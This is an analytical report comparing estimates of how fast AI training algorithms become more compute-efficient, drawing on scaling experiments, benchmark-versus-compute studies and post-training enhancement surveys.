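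Together, the tested innovations reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 at this scale. In the first version of the paper, the combined gain was a factor of 6.3. The team multiplied this by estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design that splits a network into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token; 3 for better datasets; and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The product is about 60, and the historical estimate is more than 350 times larger.

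### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

One possible explanation is that the innovations save more compute in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in eight sizes each. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and the Transformers 1.6 to 29 million.

The LSTM fell further behind the Transformer as compute rose. At a loss of 5.3, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At a loss of 4.4, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* places at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. The gain grew about fourfold over a 30-fold increase in compute.

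The scaling curves for the modern and Retro Transformers were almost parallel, so improvements to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at each scale tested. The gap between AdamW-style training and plain gradient descent also changed little with scale. Among the innovations tested, only the move from LSTMs to Transformers clearly made the scaling curve steeper.

### How one old invention can look like continuing progress

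A simplified example shows why a steeper curve matters so much. Suppose the loss of an old design is E + a/C^0.06 and the loss of a new one is E + b/C^0.08, where C is training compute and E is the floor they share. To match a new model trained with compute C, a developer using the old design needs compute proportional to C^(0.08/0.06), or C^1.33. Dividing that by C gives the compute-equivalent gain, which grows in proportion to C^0.33. If the gain is 10 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, it develops like this:

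| Compute for the new design (FLOP) | Compute the old design needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 100 |
| 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 10,000 |

The new design's advantage over the old one grows tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes just under five years, and the advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year even if nobody invents anything else.

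The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which earlier design each year's best model is compared with. In the paper's calculation, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, the old design. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the first version of the new design, the efficiency gain stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero.

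Statistical models such as Ho and colleagues' preferred formula assume that the slope never changes. Because the largest training runs grew over time, such a model can make the growing advantage of one old invention look like a steady stream of new ones. The compute savings are still real for anyone who would otherwise have trained a large LSTM, but the measured rate of progress would fall if compute stopped growing.

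*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, illustrates how much the estimated gain depends on training scale. Gundlach and colleagues' first set of results implies a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If developers had kept training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain would have come from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so it is weak evidence of how many further improvements to expect at fixed compute.

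### Extrapolating to the largest models

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for leading models in 2023. They then added the gain from Chinchilla scaling. Like Ho and colleagues, they calculated this gain instead of measuring it. The Chinchilla recipe and OpenAI's older one nearly agree at moderate scales but diverge at larger ones, so this gain also grows with compute, even though the underlying curve has the same exponent. It reaches 3.7 at the 2023 scale, more than twice the highest figure in the final version of Ho and colleagues' paper.

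The conference version of the paper, presented at ICML in 2026, kept the original totals. A revision in November 2026 changed them considerably.

| | Original version | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over an LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer's gain over an LSTM at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Extrapolated gain from all innovations by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
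| Part from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 725 | 352 |
| Part from Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Share of the two combined, on a logarithmic scale | 89% | 88% |
| Average yearly factor, 2012–2023 | 2.23 | 2.1 |

The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from the innovations that save a constant proportion of compute, including the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. By 2025, when the original analysis's trend line reaches about 10²³ FLOP, the total rises to 21,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of it.

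Gundlach and colleagues compare their total gain of 6,930 times with Ho and colleagues' 22,000 and conclude that the experiments explain most of the historical gain. The two totals look closer than they should because they cover different periods. The 22,000 covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023, whereas the 6,930 covers eleven years, at an average of 2.23 times a year. At one halving every eight months, the historical gain over eleven years would be about 90,000, which is 13 times the original experimental total and 27 times the revised one. It is fairer to compare the yearly factors, which are 2.1 to 2.2 for the experiments and 2.8 for the historical estimate. This comparison suggests that the experiments account for about three-quarters of the historical rate.

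The choice of compute trend also affects the rate. The analysis uses a trend for notable models in general, which gives 10²³ FLOP for 2025, about a thousandth of what the largest training runs used. The gain for those runs was much larger if the Transformer's advantage keeps growing as the extrapolation assumes, but it could be smaller if the curve bends above the tested range.

### How far to trust the slope

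The evidence for a larger gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP than at 10¹⁵ is direct. The figures for 2023 and 2025 are much less certain because they depend on extending the fitted lines over five orders of magnitude or more. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the lines to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, and according to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷. The slope of the LSTM line is therefore based on runs that span less than one order of magnitude of compute.

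A small error in that slope can greatly change the extrapolated gain. In the simplified example above, the gain grows 46-fold when compute rises by five orders of magnitude, but it would grow only 14-fold if the old design's exponent were 0.065 instead of 0.06. The paper's revision shows the same sensitivity, since the extrapolated total fell by half even though the measured gains at small scale rose slightly. The revision gives a range of 485 to 35,860 for the total, equivalent to 1.75 to 2.6 times a year.

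Poor tuning of the LSTMs could also have exaggerated the difference. Gundlach and colleagues spent equal effort on finding learning rates for both designs, but researchers have had years to learn how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. The team lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. Their Transformer results are better supported, because the scaling exponent of 0.094 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another study found using the same tokenizer.

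The short training passages may have biased the comparison the other way. Each was only 128 tokens long, so the experiments captured little of Transformers' strength on long documents.

Earlier experiments at the University of Chicago offer some independent evidence on scale. In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) distinguished "compute-independent" advances, which help about equally at every scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They tested several of each on scaled-down copies of GPT-2. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the paper's authors, describes a model of about 165 million parameters and a combined gain of 3.5 from the compute-independent advances. A later version of the paper reports results for models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and gives the 3.5 figure for the smaller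 one.

The team trained every version for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps each modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If a modified model never reached that loss, they used the modified model's best loss as the target.

| Change to the model | Type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
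| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the attention calculation, and sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one, as Foley and colleagues expected. But some of these figures are hard to interpret. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified version. By the paper's definition, this should have produced a gain above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. The multi-query attention figures are inconsistent in the same way, though by a smaller margin.

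The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent advances also fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiments covered only two sizes and used short runs, so this may not be a lasting trend, but it doesn't support the idea that these advances help equally at every scale. A gain of 3.5 measured at small scale may not hold for a frontier model.

In this study, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. For the smaller model, the product was 3.65 and the measured combined gain was 3.48. Gundlach and colleagues found much more overlap, perhaps because they removed components from a modern design while the Chicago team added components to an older one, which would fit the Model T explanation.

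The Chicago team didn't train an LSTM, so its estimate for the Transformer comes from published translation results. The best older English-to-German model used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a basic Transformer did slightly better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23-fold. A comparison with a larger Transformer gives about 52-fold. These figures are lower than the gains that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017, which are 91-fold in the original paper and about 77-fold in the revision. Both sets of estimates put the Transformer's gain far higher at the scale of 2017 than in the tiny models of the MIT experiments. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain, but that share depends mostly on published comparisons, not the team's own runs.

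### Innovations the experiments leave out

The assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ in the other. Both found that the advantage grew with compute. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the MIT group's summary on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for the disagreement. Mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter than dense models do, so a comparison that uses the same ratio for both puts mixture-of-experts at a disadvantage. The commenter estimates gains of 3 to 6 times when the models are trained on suitable amounts of data.

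Correcting this would raise the overall rate only modestly. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 in the revised total gives about 11,800, or 2.3 times a year over eleven years. The correction would change the interpretation more, because an even greater share of progress would then depend on scale.

Better data is a more serious omission. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text and left data improvements out of their extrapolated totals. Their small-scale total does include a factor of 3 for data, taken from a study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, though that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, which scale-dependent inventions can't easily do.

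*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a later, larger experiment that tested data directly. The researchers represented each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025 with a published model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained different combinations of recipe and data with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least a hundred times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs.

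A model's loss depends on its training data, so the researchers instead compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 per year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65.

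That joint rate compounds to a factor of about 15 over six years, far below the 44 from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. The article describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects on benchmark scores explains 88% of the variation between combinations. But compute savings don't necessarily multiply just because the effects on scores add, and here they clearly don't, so the joint rate is the better one to use in forecasts.

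Even this rate is only about half of Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3 times a year. The article attributes the gap partly to scale, since 10¹⁹ FLOP may still be too little compute for some innovations to help. The experiment also left out improvements in tokenizers, synthetic data and new material from human experts. The researchers could test only published recipes and datasets, and companies may have developed better ones privately.

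Data may also matter less in larger models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which can absorb more material of mixed quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful with enough compute. The finding that data contributed more than three times as much as model design therefore may not hold at the frontier. The article also notes that the low value it finds for model recipes, measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, leaves out part of their benefit, because many architectural changes made extra compute usable by keeping large training runs from failing.

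The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In this experiment, models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is probably because their tests consisted of questions in ordinary English prose. The two datasets might have ranked differently on programming tests.

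### The missing experiments on post-training

All these experiments measure only pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues leave out instruction fine-tuning, and their 2012–2023 period predates reasoning models. Josephson lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the techniques the Chicago team excluded. The data experiment tested its models on benchmarks, but without post-training them first. The yearly factors of 2.1, 2.23 and 1.57 should therefore be compared with Ho and colleagues' pre-training estimate, and none can be used to estimate the post-training gains it omits.

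Researchers have begun to run ablations on post-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares training recipes by how efficiently they use compute and by the limit their accuracy approaches as compute grows. A recipe with a higher limit can reach scores that another can't reach with any amount of compute, so a single compute-equivalent gain can't always describe the difference.

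Forethought identifies further obstacles to measuring a rate. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages, including data selection and pre-training, and its effect may depend on choices made at each one. It may also help mainly on tasks unlike those used in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because a model must succeed at some attempts before there is anything to reward, and because small models tend to stop improving at a lower level. No published experiment yet shows how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

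## Benchmark scores of released models set against their training compute

Benchmarks usually test models that have been through post-training, so the scores reflect some of the gains that are not included in loss figures. Researchers who compare these scores with training compute mostly find faster progress than the factor of 3 a year estimated for pre-training. Their central estimates range from a factor of about 3 to almost 60 a year.

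Studies that compare benchmark scores with training compute use two main procedures. One is to estimate how much capability normally rises with compute and count any improvement beyond that as algorithmic progress. The other is to choose a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through those models.

### Separating the effect of compute from the effect of better methods

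The researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind who wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mainly used the first procedure. They needed a measure of capability that works over several years, but single benchmarks soon become too easy. The team therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

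The team then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k is hard because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The team therefore compared models within families, where a developer had trained several sizes with the same algorithms and data. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

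The estimate depends largely on those 12 models. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and an estimate of 4 times a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and an estimate of 20 times a year. The team couldn't explain the low k for LLaMA 3.1 and trusted it less, but saw no strong reason to exclude it. The team tries several other choices in the paper's appendix.

| Choice | k | Yearly factor | Range |
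|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, following the most capable models | 0.168 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Same k, following the models with the highest b | 0.168 | 9 | 3–40 |
| Distilled models included | 0.163 | 5 | 2–40 |
| k from all models, following the most capable | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| k from all models, following the highest b | 0.22 | 3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |
| One regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 | 20 | 7–40 |

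The estimates of 2.7 and 20 come from much the same data. When the team fitted k to all models without accounting for their release dates, k included the effect of better methods that arrived as compute grew, so it was too high and the estimate of progress was too low. Adding the release date to the regression avoids that error, but compute and release date rise together so closely that the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

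The main estimate leaves out distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train their teachers. The team admits that it couldn't reliably exclude them all, since companies often don't disclose distillation. Even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5. Putting the known distilled models back in lowered the estimate only from 6 to 5, but this is weak evidence about the effect of distillation if many of the remaining models were also distilled.

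Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, it grew roughly in proportion to compute to the power 0.454.

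Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.454, compute alone would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that growth. If training compute grew fourfold a year, better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues did this calculation with the models in METR's data and got a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

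The central figure is close to the pre-training estimate of 3, but the interval is too wide for the agreement to be strong evidence. The exponent comes from only two model families. The team also inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does. Llama 3.1 is used both in this estimate and in the Rosetta Stone analysis, which gives a much higher figure of 20, so the measure of capability seems to matter as well as the choice of model family.

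### Lines through the least-compute models

The second procedure doesn't require an estimate of k. The Rosetta Stone paper uses it as a check. It divides the capability scale into overlapping bands and, in each band, keeps the first model released and every later model that used less training compute than all those before it. Ten bands had enough models to fit a line. In those bands, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

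Such lines can be very steep when models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The team considered this method less reliable than its main one.

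Aaron Scher compared models' benchmark scores with their training compute in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The institute studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher preferred this method because it is simple and measures catch-up directly. The analysis comb­ines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher found the models that had reached at least that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them.

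| Minimum index score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023–August 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023–April 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023–July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023–July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024–July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024–September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January–September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | January–September 2025 | 16 |
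| 45 | 6 | February–September 2025 | 30,000 |

Three higher levels had only two record-setting models each, with yearly factors of 2, 6 and 11. The median of all twelve lines is 16 times a year. Scher also calculated an average on the logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the levels that seemed better supported and none to the top three. That average is 57 times a year, which the post's title rounds to 60. The upper end of the 3-to-60 range in *The Closing Window* comes from this average.

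Without the line for a score of 45, which has 12% of the total weight, the weighted average would fall from 57 to about 25. The median is a better summary because one extreme line hardly affects it. Even so, the lines for scores from 30 to 45 all cover less than nine months, so calculating their yearly factors means assuming that a short burst of progress would have continued.

### Tests for outliers and the objections

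Errors in the compute estimates are a serious problem for this method because it looks for the lowest figure. Underestimating a model's compute is likely to make that model set a record, whereas overestimating it usually has no effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of progress of around 200 times a year, before Scher corrected the figures for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B.

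To test how sensitive the rates still were to individual models, Scher removed each record-setting model in turn, identified the new record-holders, and refitted the line. For eight of the nine weighted levels, no single removal brought the rate below about 8 times a year. The remaining level, at 10 points, had only three models, and removing one could lower its rate to 1.15 times a year or raise it to about 10 million.

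A commenter on the post argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the high results. If a developer reaches a new level by using an enormous amount of compute, the next model to reach it will look like a great advance. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the fall in the average was large for removing only two models.

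The same commenter took the spread of results as a sign that the method was unreliable. With only the most confident compute estimates, the lines ranged from 1.15 to over 19,000 times a year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number, but pointed out that most of the lines were still well above 3. This is a fair reply about random error, but it doesn't address errors that push all the lines in the same direction.

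Missing models could cause one such error. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, but it had no good public compute estimate. Including it might have lowered the line's starting point and made the slope gentler. The commenter expected missing proprietary models to bias the results downwards in most cases, since some are probably more efficient than the models in the data.

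Another commenter noted that Artificial Analysis had estimated some of the older models' scores rather than testing the models itself. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested, the median was 17 and the weighted average was 71.

Scher's overall judgement was about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher made a testable forecast that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. The forecast's 80% interval was 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or from a 200th to half of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's training compute.

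The first commenter predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction in compute, but warned that this target would probably overstate real catch-up progress, so the two commenters disagreed less than their argument suggested.

The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published a score for the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject, has no estimate of the yearly rate after February 2026. A fair score would also require the 2025 version of the index, since Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

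### Records fall faster than averages

Looking only at record-setting models raises the measured rate of progress, even when the compute figures are right. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT estimated both the average gain and the fall in the least compute needed to reach a given score. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025, and fitted a regression that separates the effects of compute, release period and developer.

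The average gain shared by all developers was a factor of 7.5 between models released from October 2022 to September 2023 and models released from July 2024 to March 2025. The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is equivalent to a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. Almost all of it had appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024. With only the ten major developers included, the gain was a factor of about 2.2 and statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

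The smallest amount of training compute with which any model scored 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell much further. Mertens and colleagues found that it fell 50-fold among major developers, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and about 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

Part of the difference comes from how widely models vary. Even after the regression accounts for release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. When models vary this much, the least compute used to reach a given score keeps falling as more models come out, even if methods don't improve. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most efficient of 100 models should need only about a quarter of the compute of the most efficient of 10.

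The records can still be used to measure catch-up, but they are a poor guide to how fast a typical developer improves. Multiplying a leading company's compute by Scher's factor of 57 would greatly overstate its effective compute.

Comparisons over longer periods also give lower rates. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but did much better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimated how much extra compute an older GPT model would have needed for the same improvement, and got a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

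### Two Qwen models

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pre-training took 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher added 10% for post-training, which gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months later. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Scher estimated its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In its reasoning mode, it did better than the older model with an eleventh of the training compute. An 11-fold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to about 46-fold per year. The same reduction would have taken 7.1 months at 57-fold per year and a little over ten months at 16-fold per year.

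Scher compared the two base models, before post-training, on a different set of benchmarks and found that they performed about equally well. This suggests that Alibaba had achieved most or all of the 11-fold saving before post-training began, through a more efficient design, better data or both. Post-training then raised the newer model's performance above the older one's.

In this pair, pre-training efficiency alone seems to have improved by far more than a factor of 3 per year. The example therefore doesn't support the common explanation that the high benchmark-based rates are simply the pre-training rate of 3 plus a large gain from post-training. But this is only one pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were near the record for efficiency when they came out. Pre-training and post-training gains are also hard to separate, because developers can put worked solutions and text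 written by other models into the pre-training data. A base model can then do better on benchmarks without being much better at predicting ordinary text.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide wider evidence on how much post-training adds. They used about 5,000 existing test results and tested over 2,000 more models themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. Base models came close to this score on MMLU-Pro but fell far below it on difficult mathematics and on following instructions.

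How much progress post-training seems to contribute depends on the tests. Its contribution will appear larger on an index with a lot of mathematics and programming than on one made up of knowledge questions.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the limits changed over time. They fitted the limits to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the limits stayed about the same, while the limit for mathematics kept rising. They later tested models released up to March 2026, and mathematics was again the main exception.

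A stable limit means that the best developers needed about as much pre-training compute as before to reach a given score. That is hard to reconcile with a general rate of 16 or 57 times a year. The test isn't very sensitive, though. Zhang and colleagues allowed a two-point margin, so they would still have counted the limit as stable if the share of new models above the old limit had doubled from 2% to 4%. Their standard test procedure may also have restricted how much reasoning models could reason.

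### What the estimates count as training

Published descriptions of these estimates disagree about whether they include post-training. Both Scher and Whitfill et al. say that their estimates do, but Epoch AI labels those two and the Rosetta Stone estimates "mostly pre-training". Each description is partly right, because the scores come from models that have been through post-training, while the compute figures mostly cover pre-training. The estimates therefore measure how much the pre-training compute behind a finished model with a given score falls each year, without counting the compute spent on post-training.

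The size of the resulting error depends on how fast post-training's share of compute grows. Suppose a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, almost all of it in pre-training. Two years later, another model reaches the same score with 4 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

| | Compute counted for the newer model | Fall over two years | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 4 × 10²³ | 25 times | 5 times |
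| All training | 8 × 10²³ | 12.5 times | 3.5 times |

Post-training has grown from almost none of training compute to half of it. Leaving it out of the compute count doubles the measured gain over two years, which makes the yearly rate about 1.4 times too high (the square root of 2). If its share had grown to 90% instead, the two-year gain would be ten times too high and the yearly rate about 3.2 times too high.

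Correcting for an inflation factor of 1.4 would lower Scher's median from 16 to about 11, so the inflation can't explain most of the difference from the pre-training estimate of 3. The existing studies' estimates are probably inflated by less than that. Scher believed that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in the data, with Grok 4 among the exceptions. Mertens and colleagues counted fine-tuning tokens where developers disclosed them, and their results hardly changed when they left those tokens out. However, they had excluded reasoning models, which are the most likely to have used a lot of compute in post-training.

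The error could be larger in studies of newer models. Epoch AI says GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A database that recorded only GPT-5's pre-training compute would make the model look more efficient than it was.

### Teachers, longer answers and familiar tests

Counting the compute used to train teacher models can change the comparison much more than counting a developer's own post-training. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits distillation from stronger models for the reasoning ability of the smaller Qwen3 models. The 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't include any teacher's training. If the teacher had taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a developer starting without one would have needed 5.8 × 10²⁴ in total, and the saving over Qwen2.5-72B would fall from a factor of 11 to about 1.5.

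That correction would be too large for the part of the gain already present in the base model, unless the pre-training data also came from a teacher. Scher included distilled models without this correction because developers trying to catch up will normally use whatever models exist. A company that keeps its best model private, or blocks competitors from using it, makes catching up this way harder.

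Test-time compute also raises the estimates, because Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, so newer models could make up for less training with longer answers. In the Qwen example, the newer model generated about 60 million tokens during the index tests and the older one 8.5 million, but the newer model used about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the newer model used about 30% as much compute to answer, so this pair didn't simply swap training compute for test-time compute. If the two models were similar in size, the newer one could easily use more compute to answer.

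Scher thought the omission mattered little for dangerous capabilities, because completing a dangerous task once usually costs little. The first commenter replied that current models are far from that level of danger, and that running costs matter for the ordinary work they can do now. Mertens and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding ten reasoning models, including o1, so their estimate leaves out any gains from reasoning training. Comparing matched models with and without that training can measure those gains more directly.

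Developers can also train models to do well on the tests. This raises the estimates if newer models benefit more than older ones did, which seems likely. The Artificial Analysis index includes tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps, and few developers trained for those in 2023. Newer models may also have seen more of the test questions in their training data.

The Rosetta Stone paper looked for signs of this in benchmarks from 2024 onwards, comparing nine for which leading developers had reported results with ten for which they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. At the paper's average k, however, 0.12 units equals the gain from doubling training compute. If that advantage had built up over two years, it would have inflated the yearly rate by a factor of about 1.4, as much as in the post-training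 example. The test can't show whether the advantage grew over time, because it compares types of benchmark, not older models with newer ones.

These errors can multiply. If growth in post-training compute and training towards benchmarks each inflated the yearly rate by a factor of 1.4, together they would nearly double it, without counting the effects of teacher models or the choice of record-setting models. On the other hand, the benchmark studies don't measure post-training gains that their tests don't reward. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on both the loss-based estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper, guesses that progress is about 10-fold a year once all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

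## Before-and-after comparisons that isolate post-training

The benchmark scores of released models reflect both pre-training and post-training. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the same pre-trained model with and without an enhancement, so that any difference in score comes from the enhancement. They then convert that difference into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in pre-training compute that would improve the score by the same amount.

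Studies of this kind find 5- to 30-fold gains from many post-training enhancements and a roughly 10-fold gain from the training behind early reasoning models. Each figure is the size of a single improvement, not a yearly rate.

### The first survey of post-training gains

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt in 2023. They collected results from papers that introduced enhancements and sorted the enhancements into five classes. The table gives one example of each class.

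| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for intermediate steps | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
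| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has a model explore and test many attempts | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
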